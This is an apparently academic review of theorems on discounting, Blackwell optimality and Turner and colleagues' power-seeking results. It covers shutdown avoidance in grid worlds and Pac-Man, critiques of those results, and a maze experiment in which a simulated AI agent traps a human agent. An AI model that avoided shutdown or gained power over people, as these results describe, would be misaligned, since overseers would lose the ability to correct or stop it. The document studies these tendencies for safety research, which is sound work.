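- At s₀, the agent can rest for a reward of 0 and stay there, or try to advance for a reward of −3. A try takes it to s₁ with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it at s₀.
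- At each state from s₁ to s₈, the reward is 0 and the agent has no choice. It moves one state forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls back to s₀.
- The last state, s₉, is terminal and gives a reward of 1 at every step.

(Adding 1 to every reward brings them all into the range from −2 to 2 without changing the order of the policies.)

A try leads to nine forward moves in a row with probability 1/2⁹, or 1/512. If it succeeds, the stream of rewards starts nine steps later and is worth γ⁹/(1−γ). A try is therefore worthwhile when γ⁹/(1−γ) exceeds 3 × 512 = 1,536.

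| γ | Effective horizon | Expected gain from one try (cost: 3) | Optimal action at s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.18 | rest |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.94 | rest |
| 0.99935 | 1,545 | 3.00 | tie |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 19.5 | try |

Resting is optimal even at γ = 0.999, which most people would call far-sighted. An agent that rests gets nothing, while one that keeps trying is certain to reach s₉ eventually and then collects 1 per step forever. But the agent needs 512 tries on average to succeed, losing 1,536 in total reward, and it takes a horizon of about 1,536 steps to make up that loss. Each extra state in the row doubles the number of tries. With 20 states, the optimal policy stops changing only at a horizon of about 1.6 million steps.

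### Deterministic environments

This construction doesn't work without chance, because every try would succeed. Allamigeon and colleagues instead let the agent either stay at the start for a reward of 0 or go round a loop whose successive rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial p. Going round is worth it exactly when p(γ) is positive, so the Blackwell threshold is the largest root of p between 0 and 1. They then need polynomials with small whole-number coefficients and a root very close to 1.

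Even with a simple loop, the optimal policy may settle only at a long effective horizon. Suppose the first ten moves of a 21-step loop each give a reward of −1 and the remaining eleven each give +1. Each round gives a total reward of 1, so going round is average-optimal. But because the negative rewards come first, the agent prefers to stay put until its effective horizon reaches about 111 steps, more than five times the length of the loop. More complicated polynomials give the much longer horizons in the table of bounds.

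In deterministic environments, average optimality is guaranteed at a much shorter horizon than the known bounds give for Blackwell optimality. For five or more states, Allamigeon and colleagues show that every optimal policy is average-optimal once 1/ρ exceeds 4W·C(n+1, 3), which grows with the cube of the number of states. With 100 states and W = 1, this is about 670,000. For Blackwell optimality in the same environment, the explicit formula in the first row of the table gives about 8 × 10²⁹. An agent with a horizon of a million steps would therefore always reach the best long-run average, but among the routes that tie on that average, it might still choose one that is not Blackwell-optimal.

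### Where the optimal policy never settles

Blackwell's proof relies on a finite list of policies whose values are rational functions of γ. Pitera and Stettner note that counterexamples exist when there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent walks along an endless line with no reward on the way. After k steps it can stop for good and collect k/(k+1) at every step. Taking one more step is worthwhile when γ(k+1)/(k+2) exceeds k/(k+1), that is, when the effective horizon is greater than (k+1)². The agent therefore stops after about 100 steps if its horizon is 10,000, and after about 1,000 if it is a million. However high γ is, raising it far enough toward 1 makes the agent walk further.

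The list of policies can also become infinite when there are few states. Pitera and Stettner study agents that care about risk as well as expected reward. Such an agent's best rule can change with the date, because discounting shrinks later rewards and so makes the agent less and less sensitive to their risk. A weaker version of Blackwell's theorem holds if every state can lead to every other in one step under every action. For any fixed date, once γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted agent follows on that date is optimal for the long-run average version of the problem when used at all times.

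In a robust decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities for each action and judges a policy by the worst case in that set. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, construct such a process in which the optimal action keeps alternating as γ approaches 1. They start with a single action, taken in a state with zero reward. At each step, the agent leaves this state with probability α and moves to a terminal state with reward −1 or one with reward 0. An adversary chooses α and can send at most a fraction 1−α of the departures to the −1 state. A smaller α lets the adversary make that outcome more likely but also delays it.

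The worst choice for the agent is α = (√(1−γ) − (1−γ))/γ. This is 0.24 at γ = 0.9, 0.09 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, so it keeps moving towards 0 as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues then give the agent two actions with slightly different sets of possible probabilities. The boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. Each time the worst cases of the two actions meet at a crossing, the actions tie and the better one changes. This happens infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so neither action is Blackwell optimal.

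This example needs sets with unusually intricate boundaries. If the uncertainty about each action is separate from the uncertainty about the others, the sets used in practice, such as all probabilities within a given distance of an estimate, do have Blackwell optimal policies. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that even with intricate boundaries, for any margin, however small, some fixed policy stays within that margin of the best worst-case return per step for every γ close enough to 1, even though the optimal policy keeps alternating.

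Larger losses are possible when the uncertainties about different actions are linked. Grand-Clément and colleagues adapt the Big Match, a classic game, in which an adversary fixes a number p between 0 and 1 that the agent does not know. If the agent ends the game, there is a probability of 1−p that it receives 1 at every later step, and otherwise it receives nothing. While it continues, it receives p per step on average. The discounted solution is to end the game at each step with a small probability that falls towards 0 as γ rises, so every discount factor has a different optimal policy. Each of these policies eventually ends the game, so its long-run average reward is 0 if p = 1. An agent that tosses a coin once to decide whether to end the game immediately or continue for ever gets an expected long-run average of 1/2 whatever p is.

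## Pac-Man and a grid world with states that cannot be left

When γ is close to 1, where an agent settles depends only on long-run reward. For goals drawn at random, the optimality probability of each destination can then be found by counting. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has three rows and four columns, with a wall in one square and eleven open squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the rightmost squares of the top and middle rows are terminal. In the textbook, the top terminal square gives a reward and the one below it gives a penalty, so the optimal policy leads to the top one and avoids the other.

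Some reward functions make the penalty square, which Turner and colleagues take to represent shutdown, the best place to be. To show that there is still a general reason to avoid it, they draw each square's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. If the agent can stay in any square, 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell optimal policies that avoid the penalty square.

### Counting the places to stay

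The fraction comes from a general rule for environments in which every trajectory worth considering ends in a 1-cycle. If the agent can reach n such cycles, a Blackwell optimal policy ends in one of any chosen k of them with probability k/n.

1. A Blackwell optimal policy is also average-optimal, so it ends in the 1-cycle with the highest reward among those the agent can reach.
2. Rewards come from a continuous distribution, so the chance of a tie for highest is zero.
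3. The rewards are independent and have the same distribution, so each of the n is equally likely to have the highest.

So if one group has more than K times as many 1-cycles as another, it is more than K times as likely to contain the agent's final state. In the grid, the agent could also move between several squares forever, but the average reward on such a loop is never higher than the reward of its best square, where the agent could stay. That leaves eleven 1-cycles to consider. A policy that enters the shutdown square ends there, and doing so is optimal for 1/11 of reward functions.

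The length of the route doesn't matter in this limit. Turner and colleagues point out that if the agent will end up in the shutdown square unless it acts to prevent it, prevention is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complex the required action is. At any fixed γ the length does matter, because long preparations delay the benefit beyond the effective horizon.

Far-sightedness can make shutdown more or less likely, depending on where the agent is. An agent directly below the shutdown square can stay, move left or enter it. A myopic agent picks the highest of the three rewards, so it enters for 1/3 of reward functions, compared with 1/11 for a far-sighted agent. The order reverses in the bottom left corner, four moves away. A myopic agent moves only to squares with higher rewards than its own, so it reaches the shutdown square only if the rewards rise at every step. It gets there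 for fewer than 2 per cent of reward functions, compared with 9 per cent for a far-sighted agent.

The counting rule applies equally to all eleven squares, so for 10/11 of reward functions, a far-sighted agent also avoids the square that the textbook rewards. Two far-sighted agents with independently drawn goals both avoid the shutdown square with probability 100/121, or 83 per cent, but they settle in the same square with probability only 1/11, or 9 per cent. With 100 places to stay, the probabilities are 98 per cent and 1 per cent. As the number of places to stay grows, two such agents become more likely to both avoid any particular one and less likely to settle in the same one.

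The move that keeps the most 1-cycles reachable can differ from the one that most reward functions favour. In another example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can move to X, where it can stay, or to Y, which leads to two terminal states. X also leads to Y, so an agent at X can still reach all three places to stay, while an agent at Y can reach only two. Yet near γ = 1, two thirds of reward functions favour moving to Y. An agent whose best destination lies beyond Y has no reason to go through X, because if X's reward were high enough to justify the delay, the agent would do better to stay there for ever. Each destination therefore counts only towards the move that starts the best route to it.

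### Why longer cycles complicate the count

If the agent ends in a loop of several states, its long-run reward is the average of their rewards. Suppose a far-sighted agent chooses between a terminal state and a loop of two states. The terminal state's reward is a single draw from the reward distribution, while the loop's long-run reward is the average of two draws, which has the same mean but varies less. How much this matters depends on the reward distribution.

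| How each state's reward is drawn | Share of reward functions that favour the loop |
|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 50% |
| Larger of two uniform draws | 47% |
| Square of a uniform draw | 54% |

When high rewards are common, as in the second row, a single draw usually lies above the mean, so the terminal state is optimal more often than the loop; the reverse holds when low rewards are common, as in the third row. Even with uniform rewards, if there are two terminal states, the two-state loop is optimal less often than either of them, for 7/24 of reward functions rather than 1/3.

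Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with a one-sided comparison. Suppose every trajectory in one branch ends in a 1-cycle, while a second branch has separate 1-cycles and some longer loops. The longer loops give the agent more options in the second branch, so they cannot lower its optimality probability. If the second branch is K times as likely as the first to be optimal without the longer loops, it is at least K times as likely with them.

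### Permuting the rewards

Independence of rewards is a strong assumption, and Turner and colleagues replaced it in a 2021 rewrite of their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They start with any list of rewards, consider every way of assigning them to the states, and count the assignments that favour each action. The set of these assignments is called the orbit of the reward function.

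If eleven different rewards are assigned to the squares of the grid, the highest falls on the shutdown square in exactly 1/11 of the possible assignments, so 10/11 of the orbit avoids shutdown when γ is close enough to 1. This holds whether the rewards are evenly spread or one is huge and the other ten are tiny. The same method works for an observer who is unsure of the reward function, because a probability distribution over reward functions can also be permuted. If rewards are independent with a common distribution, permuting the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so a result that holds for most of every orbit holds for that distribution itself.

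### When one branch contains a copy of another

For some choices, the permutation method gives a result at every discount factor. Suppose the agent can go left to a state L and then to a terminal state L₁, or right to a state R and then to either of two terminal states, R₁ and R₂. The right branch contains a copy of the left branch, with R in place of L and R₁ in place of L₁.

If going left is strictly better under some reward function, swapping L's reward with R's and L₁'s with R₁'s makes going right strictly better. After the swap, the right branch can return at least as much as the left branch did before, while the left branch returns what the agent would previously have got from R followed by R₁, which was less. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. At least as many reward functions therefore favour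 right as left.

This argument does not depend on γ. The 120 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 to the five states divide as follows.

| γ | Assignments that favour left | Assignments that favour right |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 72 |
| near 1 | 40 | 80 |

A myopic agent compares only L with R, so neither side has an advantage. At γ = 0.5, with this list, the agent goes toward the 8, and three of the five states are on the right. Near γ = 1, it compares L₁ with the better of R₁ and R₂. In this example, the tendency to go right is strongest for a far-sighted agent, but it doesn't require one.

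Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 generalises the argument. If the trajectories available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, then for most of every orbit the first action is at least as likely to be optimal, at every γ. One of the proposition's two further conditions is that the agent cannot reach the states in either branch by taking a different action at the start, which rules out cases such as X and Y above.

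The relabelling must also consist of swaps between pairs of states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. One trajectory puts two thirds of its weight on state 3 and one third on state 2, while another puts two thirds on state 1 and one third on state 3. Rotating the three labels turns one trajectory into the other. If only one state has a reward, the first trajectory is better when that state is 2 or 3, and the second is better only when it is 1. So one trajectory can be better for more of the reward functions in an orbit, even though relabelling the states turns it into the other.

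### Why shutdown needs a far-sighted agent

Proposition 6.9 usually does not cover shutdown, the most important application. An agent that shuts down stays in one state from the first step onwards. An agent that stays on usually has to pass through other states before it can remain in one, so its branch contains no exact copy of the shutdown branch. Thorstad overlooks this when summarising the theorems and concludes that at every discount factor most permutations favour entering a room over shutting down.

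A small environment shows that this can fail. The agent can enter a shutdown state or a corridor that leads to two terminal rooms. When rewards are independent and uniform, the earlier formula shows that the corridor is optimal for a fraction 1/2 + γ/6 of reward functions, which is at least half for every γ. Suppose instead that the four states receive the rewards 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 in some order. The number of the 24 possible assignments that favour each choice is as follows.

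| γ | Shutdown | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 16 |

At γ = 0.5, half of the weight falls on the corridor, so the agent needs good rewards both there and in a room to beat shutdown. This list has only one bad reward. If the corridor has it, the shutdown state does not, so shutdown is better. At γ = 0.95, the corridor's reward hardly matters, and the agent goes to the best of the three places where it can stay.

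Turner and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem (6.13) for agents that maximise average reward. Such an agent ignores any reward it collects before settling into a long-run pattern, so the theorem compares only the long-run shares of time that the agent can spend in each state. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the first set. Corollary 6.14 applies this to 1-cycles and shows that average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle if the agent can reach at least one other.

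The corollary follows from swapping rewards. Suppose that ending in the shutdown state is the unique best outcome under some assignment of rewards. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another 1-cycle makes that 1-cycle better than shutdown. If the agent can reach m other 1-cycles, there are m such swaps, and no two swaps ever produce the same assignment. Each assignment that makes shutdown best therefore corresponds to m that don't, so at most 1 in m + 1 assignments can make it best.

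### Dying in Pac-Man

In the game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the game but replace its score with arbitrary rewards for states. Suppose the game-over screen shows the final position of the maze forever, so each way of dying is a separate terminal state. If a ghost is immediately to the left, moving left leads to one terminal state, while any other move leaves the terminal states from later deaths reachable. If there are 1,000 of these, at most 1 in 1,001 assignments of rewards make it average-optimal to die now. Surviving also gives Pac-Man the option of circling the walls forever.

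The result covers only death by this particular ghost. An agent that survives it may be heading for a different game-over screen that it prefers. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is a clearer example, because every game ends within nine moves. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour keeping the game going as long as possible. Since every game must end, this means favouring a final board that takes more moves to reach.

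If every death leads to the same blank screen, the agent has a reason to avoid death altogether, provided that it can settle somewhere else. The corollary requires that other place to be a 1-cycle. Suppose instead that the only alternative to the blank screen is a loop of two states, and the three rewards are 1, 1 and 0. In two of the three assignments, the blank screen gets a 1 and the loop averages 1/2, so dying yields the higher average reward in most of the orbit.

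### From average reward to a discount factor near 1

An average-reward agent has no discount factor, so the Pac-Man result doesn't automatically cover an agent with γ = 0.99 or even 0.9999. *From single choice to successive choices* notes this restriction, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states explicitly that the 2021 theorem applies to average-optimal policies but not to Blackwell optimal ones.

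Average reward and discounted reward can favour opposite actions. Suppose that going up leads through a corridor of five states to one terminal state, while going down leads through one state to a choice of two terminal states. One of these nine states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. If the reward is in a terminal state, average reward favours down in two cases and up in one. In the other six cases every policy has an average of zero, so average reward favours neither action. With any γ below 1, the optimal policy also collects a reward that lies on the way to a terminal state, so it goes up in six of the nine cases and down in three.

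The thesis closes most of this gap. Every Blackwell optimal policy is average-optimal, so the two criteria can disagree about where to end up only if two different long-run patterns tie for the highest average. A reward function drawn from any continuous distribution has such a tie with probability zero. There are only finitely many permutations of the states, so the probability that any reward function in the orbit has a tie is also zero. The 2021 theorem therefore also holds for Blackwell optimal policies for almost all orbits.

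That still leaves open how close to 1 the discount factor must be. In the example above, tiny changes to the rewards would break the ties, and sufficiently far-sighted agents would go down for two thirds of the reward functions in the orbit. But if the terminal states' rewards differ by only 0.001, a single corridor reward of 1 decides the choice until the effective horizon reaches about 1,000 steps. For reward functions drawn from a continuous distribution, the count at a given γ is off by at most the share of them whose optimal choice would still change as γ approaches 1.

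### What counts as a separate state

All these results depend on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that all lead to one another but not to any state outside the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the grid's shutdown square became 100 such states, each of which the agent could stay in, the agent would have 110 places to stay, and 10/11 of reward functions would favour entering the network.

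Thorstad argues that this leaves two options. If agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including when shutdown is a single state.

A defender can reply that once designers have fixed what a program observes and what actions it can take, the environment determines which observations can follow which. We can then check whether the game-over screen in Pac-Man is one state or a billion. If the program received a billion distinguishable screens, and its reward could differ between them in any way, optimal policies would tend to let Pac-Man die.

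This answers the objection that the count is arbitrary, but not the second half of Thorstad's argument. A program might distinguish a billion screens while assigning them all the same reward. Permuting rewards freely between states assumes that the reward could depend on any difference the program can observe.

Adding a record of past actions to the state can remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent has two actions at each step, and the record continues even after it has shut down. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible records, half of them for each first action. Because the two halves have the same structure, each first action is optimal equally often under independent rewards at every γ, even if one of them is shutdown. The same is true of a chatbot whose state is the conversation so far, if the conversation can always continue. If we consider only goals that ignore the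 record, the tendency to avoid shutdown returns, even though the agent's physical situation is the same.

The results are therefore best read as depending on a set of goals as well as an environment. Predicting a real system's behaviour requires knowing which differences between states its goal is likely to reflect.

### Whether most permutations are likely goals

Even with the states fixed, what holds for most permutations of a reward function need not hold for most of the goals that agents will have. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and the states of two rooms at 2 or less, so it will shut down. Swapping the 3 with a reward in one of the rooms produces a different agent, which enters that room. Thorstad calls such swaps motivationally inert, because an agent maximises its own values and not permutations of them.

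Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than pick one at random from an orbit. They reply that reward functions without a dangerous incentive may still be hard to specify. They also mention goals that people care about, such as cleaning rooms, making coffee or creating a vaccine, and note that an agent can't earn reward for any of these once someone has deactivated it. These examples are persuasive, but they support the conclusion by showing directly what each goal requires, without relying on the count of permutations.

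Restricting the count to a plausible set of reward functions can bring it closer to real goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the orbit of a reward function as only those permutations that belong to a chosen set Θ. Suppose that every reward function in Θ has n suitable permutations that turn a choice of one group of actions into a choice of another, and that different permutations never produce the same result. The agent then chooses the second group at least n times as often across most of each orbit, in the theorem's sense of "most". Because the permutations must all stay inside Θ, a critic can ask the more useful question of whether the set of goals that training might produce has this property.

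The tendency may not hold for many practical rewards. Designers tend to reward observable features, such as dots eaten or goals scored, and most permutations of such a reward would give high values to arbitrarily scattered states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* considers rewards that are weighted sums of features. The tendency carries over to these rewards if swapping states has the same effect as swapping features. This holds when each place to stay has its own feature, because the weights can then be permuted just as the rewards were. If Pac-Man's reward depends only on the number of dots eaten, there is only one weight, so it cannot be swapped with another.

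Giving simpler reward functions more weight doesn't clearly favour either shutdown or avoiding it. Adding a short program that finds the symmetry and swaps the rewards can turn a simple reward function that favours shutdown into an only slightly more complex one that favours avoiding it. But the same program also works in reverse, and even a slight increase in complexity matters if probability halves with every extra bit of description. Ten extra bits would then make the swapped function about 1,000 times less likely than the original.

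### Whether realistic models have the symmetries

Proposition 6.9 requires an exact copy, so it may not apply if there is one extra step or a different transition probability. Tarsney objects more broadly that theorems of this kind assume a lot about the decision situations agents face, but expects convergence to be more useful for prediction if future agents can acquire absolute or nearly absolute power.

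The average-reward result requires much less symmetry. For a given terminal state, the agent only needs to be able to settle in at least one other state, and the routes to the two can be completely different. However, the agent must be far-sighted enough to disregard those routes. The result is also uninformative when every policy ends in the same cycle, since all policies are then average-optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2020, and also that policies learned in practice are rarely optimal.

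Later work has made more progress on imperfect agents than on missing symmetries. The thesis first allows policies to fall slightly short of the optimum, but Turner concedes that the allowed shortfall may have to be too small to be of much practical interest. A later extension drops the optimality assumption and requires only that the agent's choice be retargetable, meaning that permuting its goals can redirect the choice. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and one branch leads to one of them while another offers the other two. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always takes the larger branch when the smaller one contains the 0, and otherwise takes each branch with probability 1/2. So no assignment of values favours the smaller branch, even though this agent doesn't try to find the best outcome.

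## Which positions on a grid are useful at short and long horizons

The share of goals that favour a move tells us where agents will tend to go. It doesn't tell us how well placed they will be once they arrive. Turner and colleagues measure this with POWER, which is the average optimal return from a state over all reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

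Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal return from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over reward functions.

The first correction subtracts R(s), because the agent collects this reward whatever it does next. If the agent stays at s or returns to it, the later rewards from s still count. The second correction multiplies the result by (1−γ)/γ. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and the sum of these weights, γ/(1−γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor rescales the weights to add up to 1, so POWER is an average reward per step, starting from the next step.

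With independent uniform rewards, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount factor, and no state has less. The highest possible POWER in an environment with n states is n/(n+1), the expected maximum of n rewards. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

### How delay reduces POWER

In an example from Turner and colleagues, one state leads directly to two terminal states, and another leads to a waiting state and then to three terminal states. From the first state, the agent goes to the better terminal state and stays there, so the first state's POWER is 2/3 at every γ. From the second state, the agent's first reward averages 1/2 and all later rewards average 3/4, so the second state's POWER is (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4.

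| γ | POWER of the two-way state | POWER of the three-way state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.725 |
| 0.99 | 0.667 | 0.748 |

The ranking of the positions reverses at γ = 2/3, an effective horizon of three steps. At lower values of γ, the extra option is discounted too heavily to make up for the wait.

The same calculation works for longer waits. If the agent has no choice for ℓ moves before reaching a state s′, the POWER of its starting state is (1−γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER(s′). Each forced move therefore multiplies the excess over 1/2 by γ. If five forced moves lead to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the starting state has a POWER of 0.508 at γ = 0.5, 0.648 at γ = 0.9 and 0.738 at γ = 0.99.

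POWER can also fall as γ rises. In another example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state and return on the next step. The POWER of its position is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 near γ = 1. When the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step, which matters little near γ = 0 because almost all the weight is on the first visit.

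This cannot happen if the agent can stay in every state it reaches. On an optimal route, the agent then moves on only if moving is at least as good as staying, so giving more weight to later rewards cannot lower the optimal route's average reward.

### From local junctions to the centre of the maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) report experiments on grid worlds. Each open cell is a state, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to any open cell next to it. They draw many reward functions with independent uniform rewards, find an optimal policy for each and average the results. Their main environment is a maze on a seven-by-seven grid with 31 open cells.

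At γ = 0.01, junctions have the highest POWER, wherever they lie in the maze. Corridor cells have less, and dead ends have the least. Turner and colleagues' formula for the limit as γ approaches 0 explains this pattern. A myopic agent goes to the best of its k possible next states, so POWER is k/(k+1). That gives 2/3 for a dead end (where the agent can stay or go back), 3/4 for a corridor cell, and 4/5 for a junction of three passages.

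With a long horizon, junctions that offer the same number of moves can differ in POWER. Harris and Suo compare two such junctions in a maze. From the first, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right, while from the second it can reach any cell in at most seven. The two have about the same POWER when γ is near 0, but the second has more when γ is near 1. As they raise γ from 0.01 to 0.99, high POWER goes from being spread across many junctions to being concentrated in a few cells near the centre. They find the same pattern on an irregular grid with 220 cells.

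We can see why in a smaller maze of nine cells, where a junction connects to two dead ends and a six-cell corridor.

1. A far-sighted agent goes to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. Wherever it starts, its POWER therefore approaches 9/10, the expected maximum of nine draws.
2. For γ slightly below 1, POWER is a little lower because the agent has to pass through worse cells on the way. The rewards of these cells are spread evenly between 0 and the highest reward, so each one costs an average of half the highest reward, or 0.45.
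3. The best cell is equally likely to be any of the nine. POWER is therefore about 9/10 minus (1−γ) × 0.45 × the average number of cells on the way, and it is highest where the average distance to the other cells is shortest.

| Cell | Possible next states | POWER near γ = 0 | Average distance to the other eight cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end next to the junction | 2 | 0.667 | 3.8 |
| Junction | 4 | 0.800 | 2.9 |
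| Second corridor cell | 3 | 0.750 | 2.4 |
| Far end of the corridor | 2 | 0.667 | 4.4 |

The junction has the highest POWER for a myopic agent, but the second corridor cell has the highest POWER for a sufficiently far-sighted one, even though it offers fewer moves than the junction.

Each map of the larger maze is coloured from its own lowest value to its own highest, so colour contrast can't be compared between maps. As γ rises, the useful region becomes smaller, but the differences in POWER between cells shrink too. An agent can always step to a neighbouring cell, so by the delay rule its POWER is at least (1−γ)/2 plus γ times the neighbour's POWER. Since POWER is below 1, two neighbouring cells differ by less than (1−γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.005, and even cells ten steps apart differ by less than 0.05. Near γ = 0, a dead end and a junction differ by 0.13.

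These small differences still matter for total reward. Being one step closer to the best cell increases a far-sighted agent's total reward by about half a unit, however long its horizon. Its effect on POWER shrinks as the horizon grows only because POWER is an average per step.

Moves that the agent cannot undo can greatly change its POWER even as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that in this limit no move can raise POWER, and a move lowers it exactly when it puts some cycle out of reach. Moving between cells of the 31-cell maze keeps every cycle within reach, so the POWER of every cell approaches 31/32, or about 0.97. If one cell had an exit to a terminal state outside the maze, taking that exit would cut the agent's POWER to 1/2. At lower discount factors, even a move that the agent cannot undo can raise POWER. For example, moving from the three-way state to its waiting state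 raises it from 1/2 + γ/4 to 3/4.

### Two agents in one maze

Harris and Suo then add a second agent, so that one represents a human and the other a powerful AI that learns much faster. For each pair of reward functions, the human agent first learns an optimal policy while the AI agent moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human agent's policy and let the AI agent learn the best response to it. They calculate each agent's POWER from its average return when both follow these policies. The human agent is at a disadvantage because it never adapts to the trained AI agent.

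A state is now a pair of positions, so the maze has 31 × 31 = 961 states. Each agent's reward for each state is drawn from a uniform distribution, independently of its other rewards and of the other agent's. To see whether the same states are useful to both agents, Harris and Suo calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states, with and without a rule that forbids the agents from occupying the same cell.

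| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may overlap | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not overlap | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so states that are useful to one agent tend to be less useful to the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". If the two agents always have the same reward function, the correlation is 1. On a three-by-three grid, the correlation rose to zero when about a fifth of the pairs of agents shared a reward function and the rest had independent ones.

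When the agents may overlap and γ = 0.1, the human agent's POWER is highest when it is at a junction and the AI agent is at a dead end. For one position of the human agent, Harris and Suo report that its POWER is 0.680 when the AI agent is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI agent is at a junction. The AI agent's own POWER is highest at junctions and hardly depends on where the human agent is.

The agents can pass through each other, so they interact through their rewards, which depend on both agents' positions. The human agent moves without knowing where the AI agent will go, so it compares its moves by their average reward over the cells the AI agent might enter. Averages over more cells vary less, so the highest of them has a lower expected value. For a myopic human agent with two moves, the better move has an expected reward of 0.667 when the AI agent has one possible next cell and 0.617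 when it has two.

If the human agent has four moves, the same calculation gives about 0.67 when the AI agent is in a corridor and 0.65 when it is at a junction, close to the published values. The AI agent doesn't have this problem, because it has learned the human agent's policy and can predict that agent's next move.

The negative correlation depends on how Harris and Suo assign rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and the agents could overlap, neither would affect the other's POWER and the correlation would be zero. The experiment shows that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict when each has preferences about where the other is, but not that unrelated goals are enough to cause conflict.

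Forbidding overlap has opposite effects at the two horizons. At γ = 0.1, it makes the correlation less negative, because agents in neighbouring cells each lose a move and so have less POWER. In the first of the two states above, where the agents are in neighbouring cells, the rule lowers the human agent's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640, below its 0.651 in the second state.

At γ = 0.99, forbidding overlap makes the correlation more negative. The AI agent can now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. The AI agent's POWER is highest when the human agent is in one of the two cells where it can be trapped and the AI agent is within two steps of blocking the exit. The human agent's POWER is much lower in those cells. Trapping the human agent can be valuable to the AI agent because the AI agent's reward depends on where the human agent is. By blocking the exit,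 the AI agent can maintain combinations of positions that the human agent would otherwise end by leaving.

Harris and Suo noticed that this effect appeared fairly suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps, but they don't publish the data for intermediate values. They describe their evidence as anecdotal and say that in early tests the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI agent moves while the human agent is learning. The correlations also don't measure the size of the differences in POWER, and they give every state equal weight, however rarely the agents would visit it.

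### When a useful position is a detour

Even with one agent, most goals may favour a move to a state with lower POWER. Turner and colleagues show this with the previous section's example. The agent can reach Y and its two terminal states directly or through X, where it can also stay.

Let x be the reward at X, and let z be the rescaled return from going to Y and then to the better terminal state. An agent at X gets the larger of x and z, so the POWER of X is 2/3 + γ²/12. The POWER of Y is 2/3, so X has more POWER at every discount factor between 0 and 1. But an agent at the start moves to X only if x is greater than z, which happens for a fraction 1/2 − γ/6 of reward functions.

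| γ | POWER of X | POWER of Y | Reward functions that favour moving to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.667 | 35% |
| near 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 33% |

As the horizon lengthens, X becomes more useful than Y on average, but going there is optimal for fewer reward functions. Near γ = 1, one third of reward functions have their highest lasting reward at X, and staying there earns an average of 1/4 more per step than staying at the better terminal state. For the other two thirds, going through X only delays the agent by one step. POWER is an average, so the large gains for one third of reward functions outweigh the small losses for the rest, whereas optimality probability counts each reward function once, regardless of how much it gains or loses.

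An agent that must make its first move before learning its reward function should choose X, the state with the highest POWER, because it gives the highest expected return. Once the agent knows its reward function, it no longer needs to keep its options open.

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER and the count agree again if we leave out routes that are never the only best choice from the start. This removes the route from X to Y. An agent at X can then only stay there, so the POWER of X falls to 1/2, below the 2/3 of Y.

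They also prove a looser connection without leaving out any routes. They divide the starting state's POWER among the available actions, crediting each action with the part that comes from reward functions for which it is optimal. In this example, the start has a POWER of 3/4 near γ = 1, with 1/4 from moving to X and 1/2 from moving to Y. For independent uniform rewards and any K ≥ 1, an action that contributes more than 2K times as much POWER as another is optimal for more than K times as many reward functions.

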